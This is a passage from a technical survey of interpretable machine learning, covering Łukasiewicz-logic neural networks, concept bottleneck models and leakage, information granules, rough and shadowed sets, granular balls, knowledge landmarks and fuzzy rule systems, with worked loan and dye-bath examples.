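CORELS doesn't use a neural network. Another approach does, but restricts the network's weights so that every neuron acts as a logical connective. It uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

| Connective | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| not *x* | ¬*x* | 1 − *x* |
| *x* and *y* | *x* ⊗ *y* | max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) |
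| *x* or *y* | *x* ⊕ *y* | min(1, *x* + *y*) |
| if *x* then *y* | *x* ⇒ *y* | min(1, 1 − *x* + *y*) |

For statements that are simply true or false, these are the ordinary connectives. For partly true statements, they can give unexpected results. If *x* and *y* are both half true, "*x* and *y*" has the value 0 and "*x* or *y*" has the value 1.

Every entry in the table is a sum that has been clipped so that it stays between 0 and 1. A neuron can do the same calculation if it applies the function

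ψ(*z*) = min(1, max(0, *z*))

to its weighted sum. The neuron also adds a constant to the sum, called the bias, which takes the place of a threshold. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1, the neuron computes ψ(*x* + *y* − 1), which is exactly "*x* and *y*". Changing the bias to 0 turns it into "*x* or *y*".

Leandro (2016), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics*, a paper first published in 2009, generalises this to any number of inputs. Suppose *p* inputs have weight 1, *n* inputs have weight −1, and the bias is *b*. Then:

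- if *b* = 1 − *p*, the neuron computes "and" over all its inputs;
- if *b* = *n*, it computes "or" over all its inputs.

In both cases, inputs with weight −1 appear with a "not" in front. If every neuron in a network meets one of these conditions, we can write a formula for the first layer, substitute it into the second, and continue to the output. The resulting formula is the network in another notation, so it has 100% fidelity and also describes how the network computes its output.

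### The loan neuron as a formula

The loan neuron has three weights of 1, so *p* = 3 and *n* = 0. A bias of −2 would make it an "and", and a bias of 0 would make it an "or". It is neither, because it needs a bias of −1 to approve applicants with at least two yes answers.

Leandro handles such neurons by splitting them into neurons with two inputs each. The biases of the parts must add up to the original bias, and no part may have a constant output. Here one part must have a bias of −1 and the other a bias of 0, which leaves two kinds of formula:

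- steady income and (savings or no past default)
- steady income or (savings and no past default)

The first formula wrongly refuses an applicant with savings and a clean record but no steady income, and the second wrongly approves one with only a steady income. Each is wrong on one of the eight kinds of applicant, whichever input stands alone. Both formulas also single out one input, although the neuron treats all three alike.

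Leandro measures the quality of such an approximation by

λ = exp(−mean absolute difference between the two outputs),

which gives exp(−1/8), or about 0.88. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in CORELS.) One of the examples in the paper is a neuron with weights −1, 1 and 1 and a bias of 0. That is the loan neuron with one question reversed, so that it asks about a past default instead of a clean record, and the approximation again fails in one case out of eight.

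The logic itself doesn't force this loss. The formula

((income ⊕ savings) ⊗ no past default) ⊕ (income ⊗ savings)

matches the loan neuron for all eight applicants, and also for every degree of truth in between. If income and savings add up to 1 or less, the second bracket is 0 and the first gives the neuron's output. If they add up to more than 1, the first bracket equals "no past default", the second equals income + savings − 1, and their clipped sum is again the neuron's output. A theorem that McNaughton proved in 1951 implies that such a formula exists for every clipped neuron with whole-number weights and bias. Leandro's splitting misses this one because it uses each input only once, while the exact formula needs income and savings twice.

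### Getting whole-number weights

Ordinary training produces weights like 0.62, so a Łukasiewicz network needs a way to push them to −1, 0 or 1. Leandro calls this crystallisation. After every training step, the original method applies a function that moves each weight towards a whole number. A weight of 0.8 becomes about 0.90 and one of 0.2 becomes about 0.10, so the network settles gradually and can still adjust its other weights.

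In the original experiments, the method recovered a formula of four "if ... then" statements from its truth table of 4,096 rows. It also found a six-condition formula for telling edible from poisonous mushrooms, with a reported accuracy of 98.9%. Leandro treated the mushroom data as a truth table to reconstruct, so this figure doesn't measure how well the formula would classify new mushrooms.

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, compares three ways of reaching whole numbers:

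- **Levenberg–Marquardt** is a corrected version of the original training procedure. The old one could change the weights by about 47 in a single step when they were only about 0.1 in size. The new version also adds skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The neuron that adds them has two weights of 1, so with a bias of −1 or 0 it is always an exact "and" or "or".
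- **Straight-through estimation** keeps a decimal weight in the background but computes with a rounded one. Weights above 1/3 count as 1, weights below −1/3 count as −1, and the rest count as 0. When training adjusts the decimal weight, it ignores the rounding.
- **Proximal regularisation** adds two penalties to the prediction error. One is proportional to |*w*| and favours weights of zero. The other is proportional to *w*²(1 − *w*²), which is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and largest near ±0.71.

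The last two always end with whole numbers, but many of their neurons meet neither the condition for "and" nor the one for "or", so the formula is only an approximation. Levenberg–Marquardt gives exact formulas more often, but it doesn't always reach whole numbers.

The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs on each of six public datasets. MONK-1 to MONK-3 are artificial puzzles with known answers.

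| Dataset | Levenberg–Marquardt | Runs reaching whole numbers | Straight-through | Proximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8% | 6 of 10 | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 9 of 10 | 60.7% | 60.0% |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 7 of 10 | 60.0% | 55.8% |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 7 of 10 | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 10 of 10 | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 0 of 10 | 57.2% | 63.2% |

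Skip connections clearly help with crystallisation. Without them, Levenberg–Marquardt never reached whole numbers on the heart disease data.

The accuracies are poor. On every dataset except MONK-1, the proximal networks gave every case the same answer, so their accuracy is a baseline that a model can reach without learning anything. The best of the other methods beats this baseline by 0.8 points on mushrooms, 0.7 on heart disease and 3.3 on MONK-2, and not at all on breast cancer. The gain is large only on MONK-3, where the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points for Levenberg–Marquardt.

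Readability doesn't cause this, because accurate readable models exist for these puzzles. Leandro's training procedures mostly fail to find them. In *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991), the report that introduced the three puzzles, an ordinary neural network and AQ17-DCI, a program that learns explicit rules, both scored 100% on MONK-1 and MONK-2. AQ17-DCI's rule for MONK-2 counts how many attributes have the first value on their list.

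Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses five of the 22 inputs and is 85.0% accurate on test patients. It came from proximal training but can't be from any of the ten runs in the table, since they all scored 60.0%. The formula predicts disease unless a patient fits at least one of two descriptions of a healthy patient. The first is low blood pressure, no abnormal change in the heart trace during exercise, and no narrowed vessels. The second is a high maximum heart rate, no narrowed vessels, and chest pain that isn't of the "asymptomatic" type.

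A doctor might easily misread "neither". If the two descriptions are true to degrees *n*₁ and *n*₅, the formula's value is max(0, 1 − *n*₁ − *n*₅), and a value above 0.5 means disease. A patient who fits each description only to degree 0.3 gets 0.4 and counts as healthy. The arithmetic is easy to check, but most readers would conclude the opposite from the words alone. Neuro-fuzzy models, which learn where categories such as "high" begin and end, raise similar questions.

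### The missing clause in MONK-3

Of all the formulas in the 2026 experiments, Leandro singles out one as an exact reading of its network, with no approximation at any neuron. It comes from a Levenberg–Marquardt run on MONK-3 and is 97.2% accurate:

¬(body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour)

In MONK-3, a model has to learn which imaginary robots, each described by six attributes, belong to a certain class. The formula doesn't name the shape and colour, but if they are "octagon" and "blue", a robot belongs to the class if its body isn't octagonal and its jacket isn't blue. Leandro describes this as the true rule and attributes the remaining 2.8% of errors to noise in the labels.

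The definition that Thrun and colleagues published has a further clause. A robot belongs to the class if

- its jacket isn't blue and its body isn't octagonal, or
- its jacket is green and it is holding a sword.

The second clause adds only robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, because the first already covers the other green-jacketed robots. The remaining attributes are head shape (three values), smiling (two) and wearing a tie (two), so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 such robots. The test set contains all 432 possible robots, and 12/432 is 2.8%, so the missing clause accounts for every error.

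Noise in the test labels can't be the cause, because Thrun and colleagues mislabelled six of the 122 training examples and left the test set correct. OpenML, an online collection of datasets, also describes the noise as added to the training set.

The training noise may still explain why the network missed the clause. A random sample of 122 robots would contain only about three of the twelve, fewer than the six mislabelled examples, so a learner could easily take them for mistakes. Two of the neural networks in the 1991 comparison also scored 97.2%. However, several rule-learning programs scored 100% after training on the same noisy examples, so it was possible to learn the clause.

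Leandro's formula is still a good example of what a readable network offers. It describes the network exactly, so it is wrong wherever the network is wrong, and anyone can compare it with the published rule to identify the twelve robots on which the network fails.

### Putting named concepts in the middle

The inputs so far have been named attributes, but the pixels of an X-ray have no useful names, so a formula about them would mean nothing to a doctor. Rudin discusses a type of image network that picks out parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow, and classifies a new image by how closely its parts resemble them. She reports accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. But the prototypes have no names either, so someone has to guess what each one stands for. In one caption, she writes that a prototype "seems to be comparing the bird's head".

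A concept bottleneck model uses names that people chose beforehand. One part of the network predicts a score for each named concept, and a second part predicts the answer using only those scores. Suppose the bank wants to decide from an applicant's bank statements instead of a form. The first part would estimate from the transactions whether the applicant has a steady income, savings and no past default. The second part could be the loan neuron.

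A clerk can then see which concepts led to a refusal and correct any that are wrong. If the network missed a savings account at another bank, the clerk changes "savings" to yes, and an applicant with one other yes is approved. The first part is still a black box, however, so the clerk can't see why it marked "savings" as no.

The main drawback is that, to train the first part, someone has to record the correct value of every concept for every training case. With 10,000 X-rays and 20 concepts, that is 200,000 labels, most of which a doctor must provide. The designers must also choose the right concepts. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical answers on all three concepts, and 70 of them repay their loans. A model that uses only these concepts has to make the same prediction for all 100, so it can be right about at most 70 of them.

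The second part of the model can be any readable form. Logic explained networks use a small neural network that takes the concepts as inputs, with a training penalty that makes it rely on only a few of them. Users can then round the scores to yes or no, list the combinations that lead to each answer, and simplify the list into a formula. For the loan decision, the list would have the four "approve" rows of the table, which reduce to three rules with two conditions each. The formula uses rounded scores, so it can give a different answer from the network when a score is close to the middle. Most concept models use a flat list of concepts, although some researchers arrange them in a lattice from general to specific.

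### When concept scores carry something else

A concept score is usually a decimal number, and the network can use the decimals to pass on information that the concept's name doesn't suggest. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the first part of the bank's network learns to give applicants with savings a score of 0.9 if they live in a wealthy district and 0.8 if they don't. The clerk reads both scores as "has savings", but the second part of the network can learn to treat them differently. The bank's decisions then depend on where applicants live, although none of the concepts is about location.

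Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about "inherently interpretable" models therefore applies here too. To check for leakage, one can measure how much the scores reveal about the answer beyond what the true concepts reveal. Suppose half the applicants with savings score 0.9 and half score 0.8, and that 80% of the first group repay and 20% of the second. Overall, half of the applicants with savings repay, so knowing only that an applicant has savings leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about repayment. Knowing the score as well reduces the uncertainty to about 0.72 bits, so the scores leak about 0.28 bits.

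Real scores take many values, which makes leakage harder to estimate. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a measure based on information theory, mainly on artificial data where they could control the leakage. It detected the trends they expected. The amount of leakage depended strongly on the number of inputs and concepts. The measurements also depended on which classifier they used for the estimate, and XGBoost was the most reliable. Tests on models that pass on decimal scores were promising but preliminary.

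Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure two kinds of leakage separately. In one, the scores carry extra information about the answer. In the other, the score for one concept carries extra information about another concept, so the score for "savings" might partly reflect income. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, leak information about the answer by design, and Parisini and colleagues found that they also leak information between concepts.

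Designers can reduce leakage in two fairly simple ways. They can round each score to yes or no before passing it on, so that three concepts allow only eight combinations. Rounding doesn't remove leakage completely, because a network whose parts are trained together may learn to give a concept the wrong value when that improves the answer. Designers can also train the second part on the true concept values so that it can't learn a hidden code, but it will then handle the first part's mistakes less well.

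Both remedies can lower accuracy. In the example with 100 identical applicants, a model that gets more than 70 right must be using information outside the three concepts. If the list of concepts is incomplete, stopping all leakage also removes that information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes the assumption that leakage is simply a defect, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats some leakage as harmless.

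A person's corrections can also do harm, even without leakage. Take an applicant with a steady income, no savings and a clean record, whom the bank should approve. Suppose the network gets two concepts wrong and predicts savings but no steady income. It still counts two yes answers and approves the loan. If a clerk notices and corrects only the mistake about savings, one yes remains and the network refuses the loan.

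## What is an information granule, and how wide should it be?

A clerk who changes "savings" from no to yes has to know which balances count as savings. The rules, trees and formulas discussed so far mostly relied on such boundaries being set already. Work on information granules is about how to set them.

Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy set theory, introduced the idea of information granulation in 1979. In *Granular Computing and Rough Set Theory*, he later listed four reasons for grouping elements into a granule: indistinguishability, similarity, closeness and functionality. His examples of granules include intervals and clusters of points.

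Zdzisław Pawlak, who developed rough sets in the 1980s, started from missing information. In *Granularity of Knowledge, Indiscernibility and Rough Sets*, he assumes that we see cases only through the attributes we have recorded. Two applicants with identical records therefore belong to the same granule, whether or not anyone wanted to group them.

Witold Pedrycz turned the width of a granule into a design problem with a numerical answer. In *The Principle of Justifiable Granularity and an Optimization of Information Granularity Allocation* (2011), he argues that one principle can guide the design of intervals, fuzzy sets, rough sets and other granules.

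### Intervals, fuzzy sets and shadowed sets

The simplest granule is an interval. If the bank counts any balance of €2,000 or more as savings, an applicant with €1,999 is counted as having none.

A fuzzy set replaces this sharp boundary with a membership degree, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how far a balance counts as savings. The bank might assign 0 to balances up to €1,000 and 1 to balances of €3,000 or more, and increase the degree linearly in between. A balance of €2,000 then has a degree of 0.5 and one of €1,999 has 0.4995, so a single euro hardly matters. But nobody could explain why the degree should be 0.4995 rather than 0.48.

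Shadowed sets, which Pedrycz proposed in 1998, avoid this false precision. They allow only full membership, full exclusion, and a "shadow" where the degree of membership could be anything from 0 to 1 (Pedrycz and Gomide, 2007). To make one from a fuzzy set, we round high degrees up to 1 and low degrees down to 0, and put the rest in the shadow.

One way to choose the two cut-offs is to balance the areas. Rounding changes the area under the membership curve, and the shadow should be just large enough to make up for the vagueness that rounding removed. For the bank's savings, this gives cut-offs of about 0.41 and 0.59, so balances between roughly €1,830 and €2,170 fall in the shadow. Other approaches exist, and *An Asymmetric Approach to Three-Way Approximation of Fuzzy Sets* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) still describes the choice of cut-offs as a key challenge.

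The loan neuron can reach a definite decision even when an input falls in the shadow. It approves an applicant with a balance of €2,000, a steady income and a clean record whichever way the savings question is answered, because the other two answers are yes. If the applicant has a past default, the decision depends on the savings, so it falls in the shadow too.

### A rough set from the loan table

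A rough set describes a category that the available attributes cannot define exactly. If an auditor has the neuron's eight decisions but can't see the column for past defaults, the eight kinds of applicant fall into four granules of two.

| Steady income | Savings | Kinds of applicant | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| yes | no | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
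| no | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Write *X* for the set of approved applicants and *B*(*x*) for the granule that contains applicant *x*. Pawlak replaces *X* with two sets that the auditor can describe exactly:

- the lower approximation is the union of all granules that lie entirely inside *X*;
- the upper approximation is the union of all granules that contain at least one member of *X*.

Here the lower approximation contains the two applicants with both income and savings, whom the neuron certainly approves. The upper approximation contains six applicants, all except those with neither income nor savings. The four applicants in the upper approximation but not the lower form the boundary.

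Researchers measure the quality of the approximation by its accuracy, which is the size of the lower set divided by the size of the upper set, here 2/6 = 1/3. This accuracy does not measure how often a model predicts correctly. With all three columns visible, every applicant is a separate granule and the ratio is 1.

The last column of the table is what Pawlak calls rough membership:

μ(*x*) = |*B*(*x*) ∩ *X*| / |*B*(*x*)|.

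It looks like a fuzzy membership degree but means something different. The neuron either approves or refuses an applicant with an income and no savings, depending on which of the granule's two kinds the applicant is, and the auditor can't tell which kind that is. With a fuzzy degree, the balance of €2,000 is known exactly, and only the meaning of "savings" is vague.

Pawlak also turns granules into rules. "If steady income and savings, approve" and "if neither, refuse" are sure rules, because each holds for every case in its granule. "If steady income and no savings, approve" is only a possible rule, with a certainty of 0.5. The sure rules cover four of the eight cases, so by Pawlak's measure the decision depends on the two visible columns to a degree of 0.5.

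The strict definition makes rough sets sensitive to noise. If a bank approves 999 of the 1,000 applicants in a granule, the one refusal moves the whole granule from the lower approximation to the boundary, even though its rough membership is 0.999.

Pawlak's granules also never overlap, which suits yes/no attributes better than amounts of money. If the bank treated balances within €100 of each other as indistinguishable, it would not distinguish €2,000 from €1,900 or €2,100, but it would distinguish €1,900 from €2,100. Pawlak notes that such relations lead to granules without sharp boundaries.

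### Coverage times specificity

Suppose we want to summarise these eight measurements by one interval:

1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 10

An interval from 1 to 10 includes every value but tells the reader very little. An interval containing only the value 4 is precise but leaves out three quarters of the data. The principle of justifiable granularity makes this trade-off explicit. For an interval *A* = [*a*, *b*],

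coverage(*A*) = (number of values in *A*) / *N*,

specificity(*A*) = 1 − (*b* − *a*) / range,

where *N* is the number of values and the range here is 10 − 1 = 9. We then choose the interval with the largest product of the two. The table shows the best interval for each number of values. It leaves out intervals with one or three values, because another interval of the same length always contains more.

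| Interval | Values inside | Coverage | Specificity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 4 | 2 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.889 | 0.44 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.778 | 0.49 |
| 3 to 6 | 6 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| 1 to 6 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.444 | 0.39 |
| 1 to 10 | 8 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

The interval from 3 to 6 wins, though only narrowly. The interval from 3 to 5 ties with the one from 4 to 6.

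The same principle works for fuzzy sets. Coverage becomes the average membership degree of the data:

coverage(*A*) = (1/*N*) Σ *A*(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>).

For specificity, we take every level α between 0 and 1, find the interval of values whose degree is at least α, and average the specificities of these intervals. Among triangular fuzzy sets centred on 4.5, the best one runs from about 1.8 to 7.2 and scores 0.36, compared with 0.50 for the interval. No fuzzy set can score higher than the interval on these data, because a fuzzy set's coverage and specificity are averages over intervals subject to the same trade-off. So the score can help us choose the width of a fuzzy set, but we need other reasons to choose a fuzzy set over an interval.

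### The answer depends on how one measures size

Why multiply the two quantities rather than add them? Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *Measures of Specificity Used in the Principle of Justifiable Granularity*, derive the product from decision theory. Let *P*(ε) be the share of values inside a granule of size ε. Replacing a value with the granule has utility *u*(ε), which falls as the granule widens, and leaving a value out has utility *u*₀. The expected utility is

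*P*(ε) *u*(ε) + (1 − *P*(ε)) *u*₀ = *P*(ε) (*u*(ε) − *u*₀) + *u*₀.

Since *u*₀ is constant, maximising this means maximising coverage times *u*(ε) − *u*₀, which serves as the specificity.

They then ask what form the specificity should take. An unnoticed measurement error would make every granule wider by the same amount. If this shouldn't change which granules we prefer, *u* must be linear or exponential in the size. A second argument, about changing the unit of measurement, leads to power laws. According to Kosheleva and Kreinovich, exponential and power-law measures had already worked best in practice.

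On the eight measurements, these formulas give quite different answers.

| Specificity of an interval of length ε | Best interval |
|---|---|
| 1 − ε/9 | 3 to 6 |
| (1 − ε/9)² | 4 to 5 |
| exp(−0.05ε) | 1 to 6 |
| exp(−0.1ε) | 3 to 6 |
| exp(−0.3ε) | 4 to 5 |

The exponential measure also depends on the unit. If we convert the values from metres to centimetres but keep the factor 0.1, the best interval shrinks to a single value. The linear measure doesn't have this problem, because the range scales with the lengths.

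The derivation also determines *u* only up to an added constant, and adding a constant to the specificity can change the result. With exp(−0.3ε), for example, the best interval is 4 to 5, but with 1 + exp(−0.3ε) it is 1 to 6. The constant drops out only if we further assume that leaving a value out is exactly as bad as putting it into an infinitely wide granule.

Livi and Sadeghian (2015), in *Data granulation by the principles of uncertainty*, write that a procedure based on the principle would leave outliers out of the granule, as happened with the 10 above. An excluded outlier can still change the best interval by widening the range used to calculate specificity. If the 10 were a 100, the range would be 99, every short interval would have a specificity close to 1, and the best interval would widen to 1 to 6. Fixing the range in advance, or calculating it without the most extreme values,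 makes the result more stable.

Livi and Sadeghian's main objection is that the principle has no built-in test of quality. The interval 3 to 6, with a score of 0.50, is the best under the chosen formula, but it may not describe the data well. Testing that requires asking people, or using the granule in a larger system and measuring the system's performance. They propose instead that a granule should preserve the uncertainty of the data, so that more varied data produce a more uncertain granule. The error of a granulation is then the difference between the two uncertainties, after converting them to a common scale. Their method would take the outliers into account, and they think the choice between the two approaches depends on what the user needs.

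### Granular balls

With several attributes, an interval can become a ball with a centre and a radius. In *Granular-Ball Computing*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that learning programs work with such balls instead of individual data points. The centre is the average of the cases in the ball, and the radius is either their average or their largest distance from the centre. For the eight measurements, the centre is 4.75 and the average distance is 1.75, so the ball runs from 3 to 6.5 and contains the same six values as the best interval above. If the radius is the largest distance, 5.25, the ball runs from −0.5 to 10.

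For classification, the usual method starts with one ball around all the cases and keeps splitting balls until each is pure enough. Purity is the share of cases in a ball that have its most common label. A ball with 18 repaid loans and 2 defaults has a purity of 0.9, so the program splits it if the required purity is 1. The result is a few large balls in regions where the cases share a label and many small ones along the border between two classes.

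Xia and colleagues describe the general aim as minimising

*m* − coverage − compactness,

where *m* is the number of balls, on condition that every ball reaches a minimum quality. Without the condition, one huge ball could cover everything. Without *m*, the program could end up with a separate ball for every case.

If the data have no labels, purity is undefined. Jia, Zhang and Pedrycz (2024), in *Generation of Granular-Balls for Clustering Based on the Principle of Justifiable Granularity*, therefore score each ball by

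(number of cases within the average radius) × exp(−γ × average radius),

where γ sets how strongly to penalise large balls. They also look more than one split ahead. In their example, a ball has a quality of 12 and its two halves have qualities of 5 and 6. A program that compares only these numbers keeps the original ball, since 5 + 6 is less than 12. But the first half splits again into two balls of quality 4 each, and 4 + 4 + 6 = 14, so splitting twice is better than not splitting at all.

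Xia and colleagues say that balls make learning faster, less sensitive to noise and more interpretable. The first two claims have a clear basis, because there are far fewer balls than cases and one odd case has little effect on an average. For interpretability, they argue from human vision, which takes in the overall shape of a scene before its details. This is weak evidence that the balls themselves are readable. With 57 inputs, a ball's centre is a list of 57 numbers and its radius combines differences in all of them, so a ball is much harder to check than a condition such as "has savings". The distances also depend on units, so measuring income in cents instead of euros changes which applicants are close together.

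### Describing the data or describing the model

Granules often describe the data a model learned from rather than the model. The rough set above describes the loan neuron because the auditor used the neuron's decisions as labels. If the auditor had instead labeled applicants by whether they repaid their loans, the same calculation would have described the applicants rather than the neuron. Readers therefore have to check where the labels came from.

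Many papers use granules only to summarise data. *GAdaBoost* (2025), which uses granular balls in a method that combines many simple classifiers, describes granulation as essentially a form of data compression. Compression can make a program faster, and the summary may be useful in itself. But a network trained on the same data may have learned a shortcut that no summary of the data would reveal.

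The balls of Xia and colleagues could describe a trained network if we replaced the true labels with the network's outputs, as TREPAN does before it grows a tree. A ball with a purity of 1 would then mark a region where the network gave the same answer for every case we tried. The network could still give a different answer for another case inside the ball, so we would have to measure fidelity on new cases.

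*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) uses granular balls to explain trained graph networks, whose inputs are nodes and the connections between them. The method first uses the balls to group parts of the input graph into larger units, so that it can account for connections that matter only in combination. It then estimates how much each unit and connection contributes, using a graph network and changes to the graph's structure, and presents the most important part of the graph as the explanation.

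### Knowledge landmarks

Dai, Pedrycz and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks*, use granules to guide training where there are no data. Engineers may have accurate measurements from only a small part of a system's operating range but know roughly how it behaves elsewhere. Dai and colleagues express this rough knowledge as landmarks, each of which pairs a fuzzy region of inputs with a fuzzy range of outputs, for example "far from a chemical spill, the concentration is low".

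To build landmarks, the program first divides the outputs seen in related situations into a few overlapping ranges. For each range, it looks for clusters of inputs that lead to such outputs. It then sets the width of each input region by maximising coverage times specificity. Training minimises

λ × (error on the measurements) + (1 − λ) × (landmark penalty).

For an input *x* and the network's prediction *M*(*x*), the penalty is

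Σ *A*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) (1 − *s*<sub>*i*</sub> *B*<sub>*i*</sub>(*M*(*x*)))²,

averaged over 20,000 inputs from the whole operating range. *A*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the degree to which *x* belongs to the input region of landmark *i*, *B*<sub>*i*</sub>(*M*(*x*)) is the degree to which the prediction belongs to its output range, and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the specificity of that range. A landmark with a narrow output range pulls the prediction towards its centre more strongly. One whose range is so wide that *s*<sub>*i*</sub> = 0 has no effect.

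Dai and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. One task was to predict a pollutant's concentration from position and time, and the other was to predict a piston's cycle time from its weight and surface area. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units on measurements from a small window (1,000 measurements in the pollutant task) and tested it over the whole range. They used four windows per system and repeated each experiment ten times, with 40 landmarks for the pollutant and 25 for the piston.

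| System and measured window | Error without landmarks | Error with landmarks | Average reduction per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollutant, about 1.5 m, 15–25 s | 7.675 | 7.258 | 5.5% |
| Pollutant, about 2.5 m, 5–15 s | 7.300 | 6.834 | 6.5% |
| Pollutant, about 2.5 m, 35–45 s | 8.285 | 6.086 | 24.9% |
| Pollutant, about 1.5 m, 20–30 s | 7.797 | 7.505 | 3.8% |
| Piston, light, small area | 0.194 | 0.111 | 37.9% |
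| Piston, heavy, small area | 0.198 | 0.114 | 38.3% |
| Piston, heavy, large area | 0.167 | 0.112 | 31.7% |
| Piston, light, large area | 0.247 | 0.121 | 48.0% |

The landmarks reduced the average error in every window, and by a large amount for the piston. The pollutant results are weaker than the percentages suggest. Always predicting the average of the test data gives an error of 7.061, and the network's error was higher than this in all four windows without landmarks and in two windows with them.

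Dai and colleagues chose λ for these results using simulated outputs from the whole range, which an engineer wouldn't have. A simpler rule that needs no such outputs kept 83% to 98% of the improvement.

They also ran controls in the pollutant window with the largest gain. Retraining a network on its own predictions for the same 20,000 inputs used to build the landmarks reduced the average error by only 8.2%, compared with 26.5% for the landmarks. So most of the benefit came from the landmarks' information about the outputs.

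In two tests, a granule's location mattered far more than its exact width. Dai and colleagues removed both the input widths chosen by justifiable granularity and the weighting by specificity. The simplified landmarks still achieved 93% of the error reduction in one pollutant window and 84% in one piston window.

The landmarks also didn't have to be complete. Randomly deleting half of them raised the error by 13.7% on average, but the network still did better than it did without any. Dai and colleagues tried 36 combinations of deleted or shifted landmarks, and the network beat the one trained on measurements alone in 35. However, they built the original landmarks from simulations of the same systems, not from what engineers said. In the pollutant task, these simulations supplied 20,000 input-output pairs. Experts' mistakes might be less random than the ones in these tests. For example, experts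 might all overestimate the same quantity.

The landmarks are readable, but they describe what the network was meant to learn. The penalty only discourages predictions that conflict with a landmark, so the trained network may still conflict with some landmarks in order to fit the measurements or satisfy a neighbouring landmark. To use the landmarks as a description of the trained network, one would have to run it across the whole input range and count how often its predictions fall within the output ranges of the landmarks that apply.

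## When can fuzzy rules be read as sentences?

A landmark such as "far from a chemical spill, the concentration is low" is close to a fuzzy rule, an if-then rule whose conditions can be true to a degree. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, fuzzy rules make models more understandable because they use linguistic terms. This helps only if the words in a rule mean what the reader thinks they mean.

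### From words to a number

A linguistic variable is a quantity whose values are words, each of which stands for a fuzzy set. The temperature of a dye bath, for example, might have the values low, medium and high. Suppose "medium" has a membership degree of 1 at 120 °C and falls in a straight line to 0 at 100 °C and 140 °C, while "high" rises in a straight line from 0 at 120 °C to 1 at 140 °C. A bath at 126 °C is then medium to degree 0.7 and high to degree 0.3.

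Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, quotes eight rules that an expert wrote for dyeing polyester. They predict the colour yield from the temperature, the dye concentration and the time. Two of them are:

- If temperature is medium and concentration is high, yield is high.
- If temperature is high and concentration is high, yield is very high.

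Suppose the concentration is high to degree 0.8. If "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, the first rule fires at min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7 and the second at min(0.3, 0.8) = 0.3. Let a high yield be centred on 20 and a very high one on 26 (these numbers are invented). Using only these two rules, the prediction is the average of the centres, weighted by how strongly each rule fires:

(0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 26) / (0.7 + 0.3) = 21.8.

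The two standard types of fuzzy rule differ in what follows "then". A Mamdani rule ends in a fuzzy set, such as "high yield". The program cuts off each output set at its rule's firing strength, overlays the resulting shapes, and usually takes the centre of gravity of the combined shape as its answer. The calculation above simplifies this by replacing each output set with its centre.

A Takagi-Sugeno rule ends in a number or a formula, for example

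yield = *w*₁ × temperature + *w*₂ × concentration + *b*.

If rule *r* fires at strength β<sub>*r*</sub> and its formula gives *f*<sub>*r*</sub>(*x*), the output is

*y*(*x*) = Σ β<sub>*r*</sub> *f*<sub>*r*</sub>(*x*) / Σ β<sub>*r*</sub>.

If the formulas are just the constants 20 and 26, the calculation is the same as the one above. A Mamdani rule can be read entirely as a sentence, but when a Takagi-Sugeno rule contains a formula, only the part before "then" can be read that way.

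Even a complete sentence may not behave as it would in ordinary logic. The expert's list also contains the rule "if temperature is medium, time is high and concentration is high, yield is high", which is logically redundant because the first rule above already covers those cases. But the weighted average counts its conclusion a second time. If the time is fully "high", the extra rule also fires at 0.7, and the prediction drops from 21.8 to 21.1. Mamdani's method overlays the shapes, so a second copy of the same shape makes no difference.

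### How training moves a word

In a neuro-fuzzy model, a program adjusts the fuzzy sets in much the same way as it adjusts a network's weights. The best-known design is ANFIS, which Jang introduced in 1993. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026) describe it in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*. Each rule has a bell-shaped set for each input,

*A*(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − μ)² / 2σ²),

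with its centre at μ and a width of σ. The program first holds the sets fixed and calculates the conclusions that fit the data best. It then holds the conclusions fixed and shifts every μ and σ slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose the dye bath at 126 °C had a yield of 24, so the prediction of 21.8 was too low. The prediction rises if the "very high" rule counts for more and the "high" rule for less. The program therefore moves the centre of "medium" down, away from 126 °C, and the centre of "high" down towards it. Each step is tiny, but if many measurements shift "medium" the same way, it might end up centred on 105 °C. The program would still print "if temperature is medium", because the label is only a name for the set, and a dyer would still read "medium" as about 120 °C.

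Khaled and colleagues measured how distinct neighbouring sets remain after training. With all inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, they use

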